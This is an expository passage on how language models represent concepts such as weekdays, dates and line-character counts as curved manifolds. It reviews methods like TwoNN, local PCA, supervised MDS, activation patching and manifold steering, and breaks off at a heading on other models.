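For the intrinsic dimension, the usual method is TwoNN, which needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Within the ball of radius $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere. In $k$ dimensions, a ball with a radius $m$ times smaller has a fraction $m^{-k}$ of the volume, so

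$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > m\right) = m^{-k} .$$

The average of $\ln(r_2/r_1)$ is then $1/k$, and its inverse estimates the dimension.

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, compared the intrinsic and linear dimensions of last-token activations from 10,000 sentences in Pythia models of several sizes, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They measured the linear dimension as the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. The intrinsic dimension was around ten and the linear dimension around a thousand. In the Pythia models, the linear dimension grew in proportion to the width of the activations, while the intrinsic dimension hardly changed. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar intrinsic dimensions in six other small models, peaking between 19 and 22 in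 the middle layers.

Straight features also produce a gap between local and overall dimension, so the gap does not prove curvature. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to track your tangent space* that the linear representation hypothesis describes a union of flat cones, one for each set of features that can be active together. If twenty features are active at a time, each point can move in about twenty directions, while all the cones together may span the whole space. These measurements also pool every kind of text, so we can learn little from them about any one concept.

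The comparison is more informative for a single group, if the data cover the shape densely. The character-count curve of Gurnee and colleagues, with one intrinsic dimension inside a six-dimensional subspace, is a good candidate. Days of the week are less suitable because their tokens may form seven tight clusters. A token's two nearest neighbours would then almost always be the same day, and TwoNN would measure the spread within a cluster rather than the circle. Noise causes a similar error on continuous curves. With a thousand points on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring points are about 0.006 apart, so noise larger than that makes the circle look at least two-dimensional. Repeating the estimate on smaller random samples, whose points are further apart, can reveal the problem.

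Another option is to divide the distance between two points along the data by the straight-line distance. For Monday and Thursday, the ratio is 1.38 if the days are evenly spaced on a circle and the data follow it, and 1 if the data fill the disc. *Curveball Steering* (2026) measured such ratios in language models and found that they differ by concept. It had to estimate the distances along the data with an ensemble of neural networks, so the result depends on how those networks fill in regions with few points.

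### Looking at small neighbourhoods

Local PCA runs PCA on a point and its neighbours instead of on the whole cloud. A short arc of a circle is nearly straight. If the neighbourhood extends $\alpha$ radians to either side, the share of variance off the tangent line is about $\alpha^2/15$, or 1.7% for half a radian. As the neighbourhood shrinks, this share falls if it comes from curvature but grows if it comes from noise, because the arc gets shorter while the noise stays the same. For a flat disc, the two components stay equal. The trend across several neighbourhood sizes is therefore more useful than any one value.

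*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports off-tangent shares of order $10^{-5}$ at every layer and concludes that the activations are locally very flat. But a neighbourhood of $k$ points spans at most $k-1$ dimensions, so keeping enough components brings the share to zero whether the activations are flat or curved.

Mackey and colleagues use the local tangent directions differently, to separate straight features from curved ones. An activation on a ray from the origin lies along its own tangent, because strengthening the feature moves the activation further out in the same direction. On a circle centred at the origin, the tangent is perpendicular to the activation. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the straight features and remove the curved ones. They tested this on a small network that adds numbers modulo 53 and also rebuilds a sparse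 list of eight numbers. When they kept only the tangent part, the network could still rebuild the list, but its accuracy at addition fell to chance. Keeping only the rest had the opposite effect.

That result used tangent directions computed from the network's inputs and carried forward through its layers. Local PCA on the activations gave noisier directions, because a point's neighbours included activations with a different set of active features. The test can also miss curvature in features that vary in intensity. A cone with its tip at the origin contains the whole ray through each of its points, so every activation on it lies in the tangent space at that point. The test would therefore classify a weekday cone like the one in GPT-2 as straight.

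### Scoring rival shapes

With labelled data, one can ask directly which shape fits best. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turn each candidate shape into a table of distances between labels. For a circle, with dates scaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance is the length of the chord,

$$d_{ij} = 2 \sin\big(\pi \min(\delta, 1-\delta)\big), \qquad \delta = |y_i - y_j| .$$

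Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) then looks for a linear projection $W$, here into three dimensions, that reproduces those distances. It minimises

$$\sum_{i<j} \Big( \|W(x_i - x_j)\|^2 - d_{ij}^2 \Big)^2 .$$

The score, called stress, comes from activations held out of the fit:

$$\text{stress} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \big( \|W(x_i - x_j)\| - d_{ij} \big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2} .$$

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, logarithmic versions of both, a circle, a circle with discrete steps, and equidistant clusters. In their prompts, they described three people, attached a time expression to each, and asked which person fit some condition. They ran eight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, five of them tuned to follow instructions.

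| What varies | Question | Best shape, by number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Who was first? | Circle 7, discrete circle 1 |
| Date | Who was born in a given season? | Clusters 8 |
| Date | Who was born in a cold or warm month? | Clusters 4, logarithmic semicircle 3, logarithmic line 1 |
| Duration | Whose event ends first? | Logarithmic line 8 |
| Frequency | Who does it more often? | Logarithmic line 8 |
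| Historical event | Who is oldest? | Semicircle 6, others 2 |
| Time of day | Who did it last? | Circle 7, semicircle 1 |
| Time of day | Who did it in a given part of the day? | Clusters 8 |

The same dates form a circle under one question and clusters under another, so the shape of a concept depends on the prompt as well as the model. The logarithmic lines are less certain because the labels in those datasets were themselves spaced logarithmically. A further test on cities directly compared a sphere with a flat map, and the sphere fitted better in all three models. Engels and colleagues had used this concept as their example of two separate features.

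The shape that wins the comparison may still fit poorly. Tiblias and colleagues score fit by the negative logarithm of stress, so higher is better. The best shapes for dates score between 2.1 and 3.3, but the circles for times of day only reach 1.1 to 1.5. Scores for rival shapes are often close together. Repeated cross-validation left some ties, which the researchers broke with 500 rounds of resampling, but resampling can show that a difference is consistent even when it is small. A control with shuffled labels was more reassuring, because the fit of a line to durations fell from between 2.2 and 2.6 to about 0.5.

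SMDS has a serious weakness for concepts with few values. If the seven days of the week have seven separate directions, a linear projection can place them anywhere, including on a perfect circle. A three-dimensional projection can't keep all seven equally far apart, because that is possible for at most four points. A circle would therefore fit better than separate clusters, even though the model had seven separate features. Holding out more prompts wouldn't help, since they contain the same seven days. Fitting the projection on some values of a concept and testing it on others would help, and a year has enough dates to do this.

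A good fit also doesn't prove that the model uses the shape. Of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B had date representations that fit a circle best, but it picked the correct person out of three only 36% of the time. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that a larger Qwen model compares numbers along single directions even though its number representations look curved.

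### Between the corners

The days of the week give only seven values, but phrases that fall between days can add more. Engels and colleagues projected "very early" and "very late" phrases into Mistral 7B's plane of day names. The "very early" phrases moved around the circle towards the previous day, and the "very late" phrases moved towards the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

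Seven separate day features plus one "early" feature would not produce this pattern, because adding the same "early" vector to every day would shift the whole heptagon in one direction. Moving each day around the circle requires a different direction for each day, so the model must combine the time with the day. Points between the corners also have a consistent meaning.

The test doesn't show that this space is curved. "Very late on Monday" might partly activate a separate Tuesday feature, which would put the phrase on the straight line between the Monday and Tuesday corners. The midpoint of that line is 0.90 of the circle's radius from the centre, so points on the line are at most 10% closer to the centre than points on the circle. Engels and colleagues judged the plots by eye and didn't measure that distance. Phrases with finer time steps, such as every hour from Monday noon to Tuesday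 noon, would make the comparison possible. A full circle would also have a lower mixture index than seven isolated corners (0.22 rather than 0.29), although their definition of irreducibility doesn't require continuity.

### A test that rejects smoothness

All these methods assume that activations lie on something reasonably smooth. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this assumption on token embeddings, the fixed vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. On a smooth $k$-dimensional manifold, the number of points within a small distance $r$ of any point grows as $r^k$, so the logarithm of the count plotted against the logarithm of $r$ should be a straight line with slope $k$. If the slope changes significantly, the test rejects the hypothesis that the embeddings near that token lie on a manifold.

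They also tested a looser structure that can have more dimensions up close than from afar, as a thick rope does. Under this structure, the slope can fall as $r$ grows but cannot rise.

| Model | Tokens | Reject a manifold | Reject the looser structure (small radius, large radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 |
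| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test, but a manifold must be smooth and have the same dimension everywhere. The estimated dimensions vary widely between tokens. In Mistral 7B, the small-radius dimension is 9 or less for a quarter of tokens and 220 or more for another quarter. Many of the failing tokens are word fragments or can appear only at the start of a word.

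A rejection can also result from strong curvature. The straight-line rule holds only below a distance called the reach, which for a circle is its radius. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting a sample of the plots. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, the embeddings could still lie on a manifold, though a sharply curved one.

The result doesn't carry over directly to deeper layers. The embedding table has one point per token, while a deeper layer has a different activation for every context in which "Monday" appears. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* found that two estimates of intrinsic dimension disagreed at layer 0 and agreed closely from layer 1 onwards. This agreement is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than passing a test for smoothness. The smoothness test also covers the whole vocabulary at once. If activations are sums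 of whichever features are active, their dimension should vary from place to place, even if each feature is a perfect circle.

However, Robinson and colleagues proved that, for generic transformers, irregularities in the embeddings persist into the output given enough output tokens. They put that number at 97 for Mistral 7B with a full context of 4,096 tokens. But a trained network may not be generic, and the theorem concerns long stretches of output rather than the activations for one concept at one layer. Their method works on any point cloud, so one could run it on the group reconstructions for a densely sampled concept such as dates or character counts.

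## Testing whether the model uses the shape

GPT-2 small has a clear circle of weekdays in its activations but can't do arithmetic with it. Engels and colleagues tested it on the same 49 date prompts they gave Mistral 7B, such as "Two days from Monday is". It got 8 right, while random guessing would get 7 on average. On 144 similar questions about months, it got 10 right, while guessing would get 12 on average. A PCA plot doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses the circle for something else, such as predicting which day a text will mention next, or doesn't use it at all.

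Two larger models do much better on the same prompts.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |

An answer counts as correct if the right day or month has the highest logit among the valid answers. (A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities.) Most of Mistral's mistakes are exactly one day or month too early (13 of 18 for weekdays and 17 of 19 for months). Neither of the larger models can do the same sums when they are written in the form "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

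In both larger models, activations on the token that names the starting day or month form a circle, which is visible in the first two principal components in many layers. Testing whether later layers use the circle requires changing it and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### Writing a new day onto the circle

Activation patching means running a model on one prompt, replacing part of an activation with a value that belongs to another prompt, and letting the model finish. Engels and colleagues adapted it to circles. At a chosen layer, they did the following on the token that names the starting day:

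1. Collect the activations from all 49 prompts and keep their first five principal components. With thousands of dimensions and only 49 prompts, a probe on the full activations could fit almost anything.
2. Fit a linear probe that maps the five components to a unit circle, with each day at its proper angle.
3. Pick a different day and compute its point on the ideal circle.
4. Build an activation that the probe reads as exactly that point, and set everything else to its average over the prompts.
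5. Put this activation in place of the original and let the model finish.

In symbols, let $W$ be the matrix whose five rows are the principal directions, and let $c(k) = (\cos \frac{2\pi k}{7}, \sin \frac{2\pi k}{7})$ be the ideal point for day $k$. The probe is the matrix $A$, with two rows and five columns, that minimises

$$\sum_j \big\| A W x_j - c(k_j) \big\|^2 .$$

The new activation for day $k'$ is

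$$x^* = \bar x + W^\top A^+ \big( c(k') - A W \bar x \big) ,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation. The pseudoinverse $A^+$ turns a point in the plane into the shortest five-component vector that the probe reads as that point. Applying the probe to $x^*$ gives back $c(k')$.

The formula for the new activation needs only the other day's label, so the activation contains nothing from a run on that day. The duration token keeps its own activation, so the model still has the number of days to add. The rest of the activation is averaged out because other parts of it might also identify the original day, and the model could use them instead.

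The researchers tried each of the other six days on all 49 prompts, for a total of 294 interventions, and ran 1,584 interventions for the months. They measured success as the logit of the original correct answer minus the logit of the answer for the new day, so a negative number means the intervention worked. At −2, for example, the model gives the new answer about 7.4 times the probability of the old one.

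Erasing the day should also give a result of roughly zero. Without information about the starting day, the model's output depends only on the duration. Each day is the old answer as often as it is the new one, so the differences cancel.

In the early layers, writing another day's point on the circle into the activation had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation from a prompt with that day. The evidence was strongest for the weekdays. The effect weakened around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the final token, so changing the day on its own token comes too late to affect the answer.

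Writing the circle also usually worked better than copying the first five principal components from the other prompt, even though the circle lies within those components. The two patches differed both in what they wrote and in how they treated the rest of the activation. The five-component patch left the rest in place, including anything that still identified the old day, while the circle patch replaced it with an average. Copying the whole activation also removes the old day, so it is the better comparison for the circle patch.

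### Using the plane from the SAE

A probe fitted to 49 prompts might depend on quirks of those prompts. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the test in the plane they had found by clustering sparse features from layer 8 of Mistral 7B. The SAE was trained on ordinary text, and they used the task prompts only to fit a circular probe inside the plane.

At layer 8, intervening with the SAE's plane clearly worked, though a little less well than with the probe fitted to the principal components. The average logit difference was −2.01 with the plane and −2.58 with the probe, so a typical intervention made the new answer about 7 times as probable as the old one with the plane and about 13 times as probable with the probe.

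They then used both layer 8 probes, unchanged, to intervene at layer 6. The SAE's plane worked better there, giving −2.32, while the fitted probe gave 0.029, about what erasing the day would give. One possible reason is that the fitted probe reads the day partly by cancelling other signals that vary with it at layer 8. The intervention would then also change activations along those cancelling directions, which may mean something else at layer 6. This comparison covers only one task in one model.

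### Why a successful swap is weak evidence for a circle

A successful swap of days shows that the model uses information in the plane, but it is little evidence about the shape. In an appendix, Engels and colleagues define a representation space as any subspace where replacing the activation's component with the one from another prompt always produces that other prompt's answer. The full activation space meets this definition trivially, and so does any subspace that contains everything the model uses about the seven days, however they are arranged. Engels and colleagues therefore also ask for the smallest such subspace.

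Even a successful swap in a two-dimensional plane doesn't rule out seven separate features. Like SMDS, a linear probe can map seven perpendicular day directions onto a perfect circle if it can use all six dimensions in which the days differ. Using this probe to write in the point for Wednesday gives the Wednesday feature a strength of 0.43. Tuesday and Thursday get 0.32, Monday and Friday 0.08, and Sunday and Saturday −0.11. Wednesday is still the strongest, so a later layer that picks the strongest day would give the right answer.

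The researchers also tested points that no real day occupies. They replaced $c(k')$ with $(r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta)$, using 21 radii from 0 to 2 and 100 angles, and recorded which day had the highest logit at each of the 2,100 positions. They did this at layer 5 of Mistral for several durations. If only the angle matters, the map of answers should divide into wedges, one for each day in calendar order, that are rotated further for longer durations. They concluded from the maps that Mistral encodes the starting day in the angle.

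The sweep is better evidence for the circle than a swap. A swap tests only the seven day positions, so a model that had learned a separate response for each one would pass. The sweep also tests positions between the days and far inside and outside the circle, where such a model could give any answer. If the answers still follow the angle there, the angle alone describes what the model uses from the plane.

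But a sliced pie is also what seven separate linear features would produce. In the example above, writing a point at radius $r$ and angle $\theta$ gives day $k$ a strength of

$$\frac17 + \frac{2r}{7}\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi k}{7} - \theta\Big) ,$$

and the strongest day is always the one nearest in angle, whatever the radius. The task allows only seven answers, so it can't show whether the model treats an angle between Monday and Tuesday as a time between them. A question about hours might.

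### Reading a circle without rotating it

Llama 3.1 8B doesn't do date arithmetic by rotating around a circle, although that is the obvious way to use a circle and the method that small networks trained on modular addition use. Engels and colleagues thought Mistral might rotate in its later layers, because they found a circle of answers at layer 25.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, gave this model similar questions about weekdays, months and hours. Within one cycle, it answered 92%, 82% and 97% of them correctly. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the model combines the two inputs, the starting value and the duration. DAS trains a small subspace so that copying it between prompts changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. On the final token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either input with over 95% success.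 Just after that MLP, they could no longer swap the inputs cleanly, but they could swap the answer.

If the model rotated around the weekday circle, a circle of answers should appear on the final token at about this point. Feucht and colleagues used the same kind of circular probe and found the circle of starting days on the starting day's token throughout the network, but they couldn't reliably find a circle of answers on the final token until layers 22 to 25.

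At layer 18, the model has an ordinary sum instead. For "six months after August" it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. The evidence comes from copying activations between tasks. Copying the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Copying it from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made the model output 14. Sometimes it output 114, perhaps because date sums never need a hundreds digit. Copies in this direction gave the predicted number over 60% of the time, counting answers with extra hundreds, and never produced a month.

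The copied activations also distinguished sums that lead to the same month. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they produced different numbers in the addition prompt, which couldn't happen if the activations encoded only a position on a twelve-month circle. Even when the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied activation produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

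The successful swaps are consistent with this. They show that a model can read the starting day from a circle on the token that names it, but not what the model does with the day afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B next treats it as a number. The circle of answers appears after the addition, so the addition can't happen there. Mistral's answer circle at layer 25 could have the same explanation, though nobody has shown that it does.

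### Along the curve or straight across

A stronger test of curvature compares two ways of moving an activation between the same two points on the curve. One path follows the curve, and the other is a straight line through a region where the model's activations don't normally fall. If the model depends on the curve, its outputs along the straight line should be less like its normal outputs than those along the curve.

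Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B. They used the final token's activation at layer 28 of 32, after the model has worked out the answer. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages. Then they moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps along each route, averaging the outputs over 16 prompts.

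Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On straight lines, probability tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any day. To measure the difference, the researchers fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities. The distance between an output $p$ and a normal output $q$ is

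$$-\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i} ,$$

which is zero when the two match. They took the distance to the nearest point on the curve of normal outputs and added it up over the 50 steps.

They also ran the test in reverse. They specified the outputs they wanted along the way and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce them, starting from a straight line. The last two columns below show how closely the optimised route and the straight line follow the activation curve, where 1 is a perfect match.

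| Concept | Output deviation, curve | Output deviation, straight line | Match to curve, optimised route | Match to curve, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Averaged over the four concepts, outputs deviated about 2.8 times as much along the straight line as along the curve. For weekdays, though, the straight line's total deviation of 0.93 is only about 0.02 per step, so much of that line also gives fairly normal outputs.

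The two routes differed in shape and also in how much of the activation they changed. Steering along the curve changed only 64 principal components, while steering in a straight line replaced the whole activation. This second difference probably matters little to the comparison, because the curve's advantage is about as large for weekdays and letters as for the other two concepts. For weekdays and letters, the 64 components cover every difference between prompts, since the 49 weekday prompts can differ in at most 48 dimensions and the 48 letter prompts in at most 47.

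A more serious problem is that the curve passes through the average activation for every day on the way, so the model is expected to output Tuesday when given a typical Tuesday activation. The test would give the same result if the days were represented by seven separate directions. A path through all the averages would still visit the days in order, while a straight line from Monday to Thursday would never activate the Tuesday or Wednesday directions.

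A flat circle does not fully explain the jumps. In the idealised week, the straight line from Monday to Thursday still passes through the slices for Tuesday and Wednesday, in order, but it spends only 29% of its length there, compared with 67% for the route around the circle. Frequent jumps between distant days suggest that the days differ in more than two dimensions at this layer, or that the last few layers respond non-linearly. A fairer test would fit the curve without some of the values, then check whether it still passes through activations that produce those values. Ages, with 91 values, would suit this test well.

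Bhalla and colleagues also steered between averages, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and saw token probabilities change smoothly. Neighbouring days are a poor test of curvature, because the straight line between them stays close to the circle. Bhalla and colleagues also point out that if each sparse feature covers a small patch of a curve, strengthening a single feature pushes the activation off the curve, which might explain why steering with single features often works badly.

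### Changing a mean without changing the spread

Measuring a second quantity makes it easier to see when steering goes wrong. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution, including its mean and standard deviation. Across lists with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100, the activations formed a curve.

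The researchers then tried to raise the predicted mean from 300 towards 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Their straight-line method added a fraction of the difference between the two average activations. When the predicted mean reached 500, the standard deviation had risen far above 100. Following a spline through the average activations kept it much closer to 100. For comparison, an equal mixture of the two end distributions would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224.

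The straight line could have worked. In the logarithm of a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the only term that depends on both the number and the mean is proportional to the mean. Averaging exact logits for means of 300 and 700 would therefore give a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. These interventions were in the last layer, where only a normalisation step and a matrix multiplication remain before the logits. So the extra spread must come from the normalisation or from logits that aren't exactly normal, perhaps far from the mean, where the probabilities are tiny.

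The spline has the same advantage as the weekday spline, since 500 is one of the means used to fit it. Sarfati and colleagues also steered using directions from linear classifiers for each mean. Gradually changing the direction along the way preserved the spread better than using a fixed direction, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

### Effects that come from the patch itself

Patching a subspace can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units. The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second is connected to the output with a weight of 2 but is zero for every input. The third copies the input and passes it to the output, so the output normally depends only on this unit.

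Suppose we now patch the direction that runs equally along the first two units. If the new input is larger by 1, the first unit differs by 1 between the runs, and the patch spreads that difference over the two units, adding 0.5 to each. The second unit, which is normally constant, then changes the output by 1. Patching the third unit would have the same effect, so the patched direction looks as if it carries the input to the output.

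To check this, one can remove the part of the direction that has no effect downstream and patch only what remains. In this example, only the second unit remains, and it is zero in both runs, so the effect vanishes. If the effect survives, the model is more likely to use the direction. One can also check whether the part that affects the output varies much on normal prompts. Other researchers have disputed whether such cases should count as illusions.

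Training a subspace to produce a large effect makes misleading results more likely. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared learned patches with copying the whole activation at the same place. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has three times the effect of the whole, the rest must push the output back by twice the effect of the whole. In a small Qwen model reading film reviews, a single direction trained with DAS just before the output had three times the effect of the whole activation there. Changing only the training objective to target the effect of the whole removed most of the excess in their experiments.

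The weekday probes are less exposed to this problem because Engels and colleagues trained them to predict a position on a circle, not to change the model's answer. They also reported the effect of copying the whole activation, the reference Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend. The subspaces in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, however, came from DAS with the usual objective, so their near-perfect swap rates could be inflated. This objective is less likely to explain the results of copying between months and addition, since the training never rewarded an effect on the other task. Feucht and colleagues also switched off 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, and accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%.

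Averaging out the rest of an activation makes a failed swap hard to interpret. No prompt produces the average over all 49 prompts, so later layers receive an input unlike those they normally process. If a swap fails, the circle may be irrelevant, or the averaging may have removed information the model uses. A simple control is to write the original day's point back while averaging out everything else. If the answer still changes, the averaging caused the change.

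A successful intervention is also evidence only about the task, layer and token where it was done. The date questions all ask the model to count forwards, and it might use a different representation to count backwards or to find the number of months between two dates. The tests along curves steered a concept that was also the answer, so they don't show whether the same approach works on a quantity the model uses only in an intermediate step. GPT-2 fails at date sums, so a better test of its circle would be to swap days in text where its predictions do depend on the day, such as a list that begins "Monday, Tuesday".

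## A worked example: how models represent counts and numbers

Character counts take many more values than the seven weekdays, enough to trace a curve, and models need them for ordinary text. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width, so predicting the next token partly depends on knowing when a line is about to end.

Gurnee and colleagues studied this task in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They removed the line breaks from prose texts and inserted new ones at word boundaries, for maximum widths of 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. To do so, it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. In one of their prompts, the width is 50 characters and the current line has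 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line.

### From ten sparse features to a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed two sparse features that were active on the last word of that prompt. One fired when the line had 35 to 55 characters and the other when it had 45 to 65. They then averaged each feature's activation at each character count and kept the ten features whose averages varied smoothly and strongly with the count. The features came from a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. At most counts, two of the ten are active, and the features for higher counts cover wider ranges.

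The group reconstruction from these ten features, averaged for each count, closely follows the curve of average activations in its six-dimensional subspace. Its slight kinks near the decoder vectors come from the dictionary rather than the model, because the features approximate the smooth curve much as a chain of short segments would.

Linear regression alone would have missed the curve. It predicts the character count from the activations after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but a high $R^2$ doesn't show that the count lies along one direction. Regression can also fit well when the activations follow a curve that advances steadily in some direction, as a helix does along its axis.

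The researchers also trained 150 classifiers, one for each count. Their root-mean-square error was about 5 characters, so the early layers hold only an approximate count. Six principal components capture 82% of the variance of the classifiers' weight vectors, compared with 95% for the average activations. The weight vectors probably need more dimensions because telling 80 from 81 depends on small differences that add little to the variance of the activations.

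Two interventions tested whether the model uses the subspace. Setting the activation's component in it to zero, at one early layer, greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. The second intervention replaced the count of 42 in the "aluminum" prompt with another count $c$:

$$x' = x - \mu_{42} + \mu_c ,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation at count $c$. The researchers did this at three early layers and on the last two tokens, giving the earlier token a count 6 lower so that the two stayed consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. As with the weekday swaps, this shows that the subspace carries the count but says little about whether its shape matters.

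### Why the curve ripples

A model could store the count as a distance along one direction. But to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable despite noise, it would need a much longer vector for 150 than for 1, and transformers rescale activations between layers, which removes much of that difference. It could instead use 150 perpendicular directions, one for each count, but these would take up 150 dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise, since the vectors can all have similar lengths, and the more the curve bends, the further apart neighbouring counts can be.

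We can see the effect by placing the counts around a circle and adding a second, faster wave. Give the count at angle $\theta$ the five coordinates

$$v(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\left(1,\ \sqrt2\cos\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin\theta,\ \sqrt2\cos2\theta,\ \sqrt2\sin2\theta\right).$$

Every vector has length 1, but neighbouring points are 1.41 times as far apart as on a plain circle of radius 1. The dot product of two points separated by an angle $\theta$ is

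$$s(\theta) = \tfrac15\left(1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos2\theta\right).$$

The similarity falls from 1 to zero at 72°, reaches −0.25 at about 104°, and rises again to 0.2 on the opposite side. Ideally, it would fall to zero and stay there, but that would take many more waves and therefore more dimensions. The leftover oscillation is called ringing. In a three-dimensional plot of the curve, the faster waves appear as ripples.

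The classifiers in Haiku show the same pattern. Each responds most strongly at its own count, less at nearby counts, and then slightly more again further away. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this ringing in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. They call such rippled curves optimal because the curves preserve as much of the desired pattern of similarity as a limited number of dimensions allows.

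The packing argument explains why rippling would be useful, but not why training produced it. PCA gives waves for any similarity that fades with distance, and word statistics alone can cause such similarity. The ringing became stronger over the first four layers as the count became sharper, which is better evidence because the packing argument predicts it.

### Rotating one curve against another

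The model stores the width of each line in its activation at the line break that ends the line, along a second curve similar to the one for the count. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, compare the count with the width. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a query, and each earlier token's activation by another to get a key. It attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query.

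Some heads in Haiku use these matrices to rotate one curve relative to the other. On a plain circle, let each character correspond to an angle $\alpha$. If the head shifts the count by $e$ characters, the dot product of a query for count $i$ and a key for width $w$ is

$$\cos\big(\alpha\,(w - i - e)\big),$$

which is greatest when exactly $e$ characters remain, whatever the width. With one dimension each, the dot product would be proportional to $w \times i$. It would keep growing along the line, without a peak near the end. So the extra dimensions make a comparison possible that a single direction doesn't allow.

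One attention head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain in a line, since the first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. Three heads in the same layer use different offsets, and their combined output traces an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions. Intervening on those two dimensions also changed whether the model broke the line.

The last step, determining whether the next word fits on the line, needs less curvature. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a true line break above another position 91% of the time.

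The researchers also used this account to disrupt the model's line-break prediction. Listings of code changes use the string "@@" as a marker, and some of the counting heads attend to it instead of the previous line break. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew those heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

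### Two descriptions of the same representation

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten sparse features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. A position on the curve determines which features fire and how strongly, and those strengths determine the position, apart from reconstruction error.

The features were better for discovery. The researchers had first tried probing and patching without them and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the position and the line width. The features showed which quantities to look for and on which tokens. The features also describe parts of the task that have no obvious coordinate, such as choosing the next word.

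But a rotation is hard to recognise in a list of features, where it appears as a separate interaction for each pair of a count feature and a width feature. Gurnee and colleagues call this needless complexity a "complexity tax". The curve replaces the list with one rotation and an offset, but finding the curve took a lot of work and required a known quantity that they could vary.

The two descriptions don't match perfectly. Three features fire over the same range of about 20 to 45 characters but respond differently to the line width, and averaging the activations for each count removes this difference. But dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into similar ranges, so in this case, at least, a larger dictionary didn't keep cutting the manifold into smaller pieces, as Michaud and colleagues had feared it would.

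### Similar curves in other models

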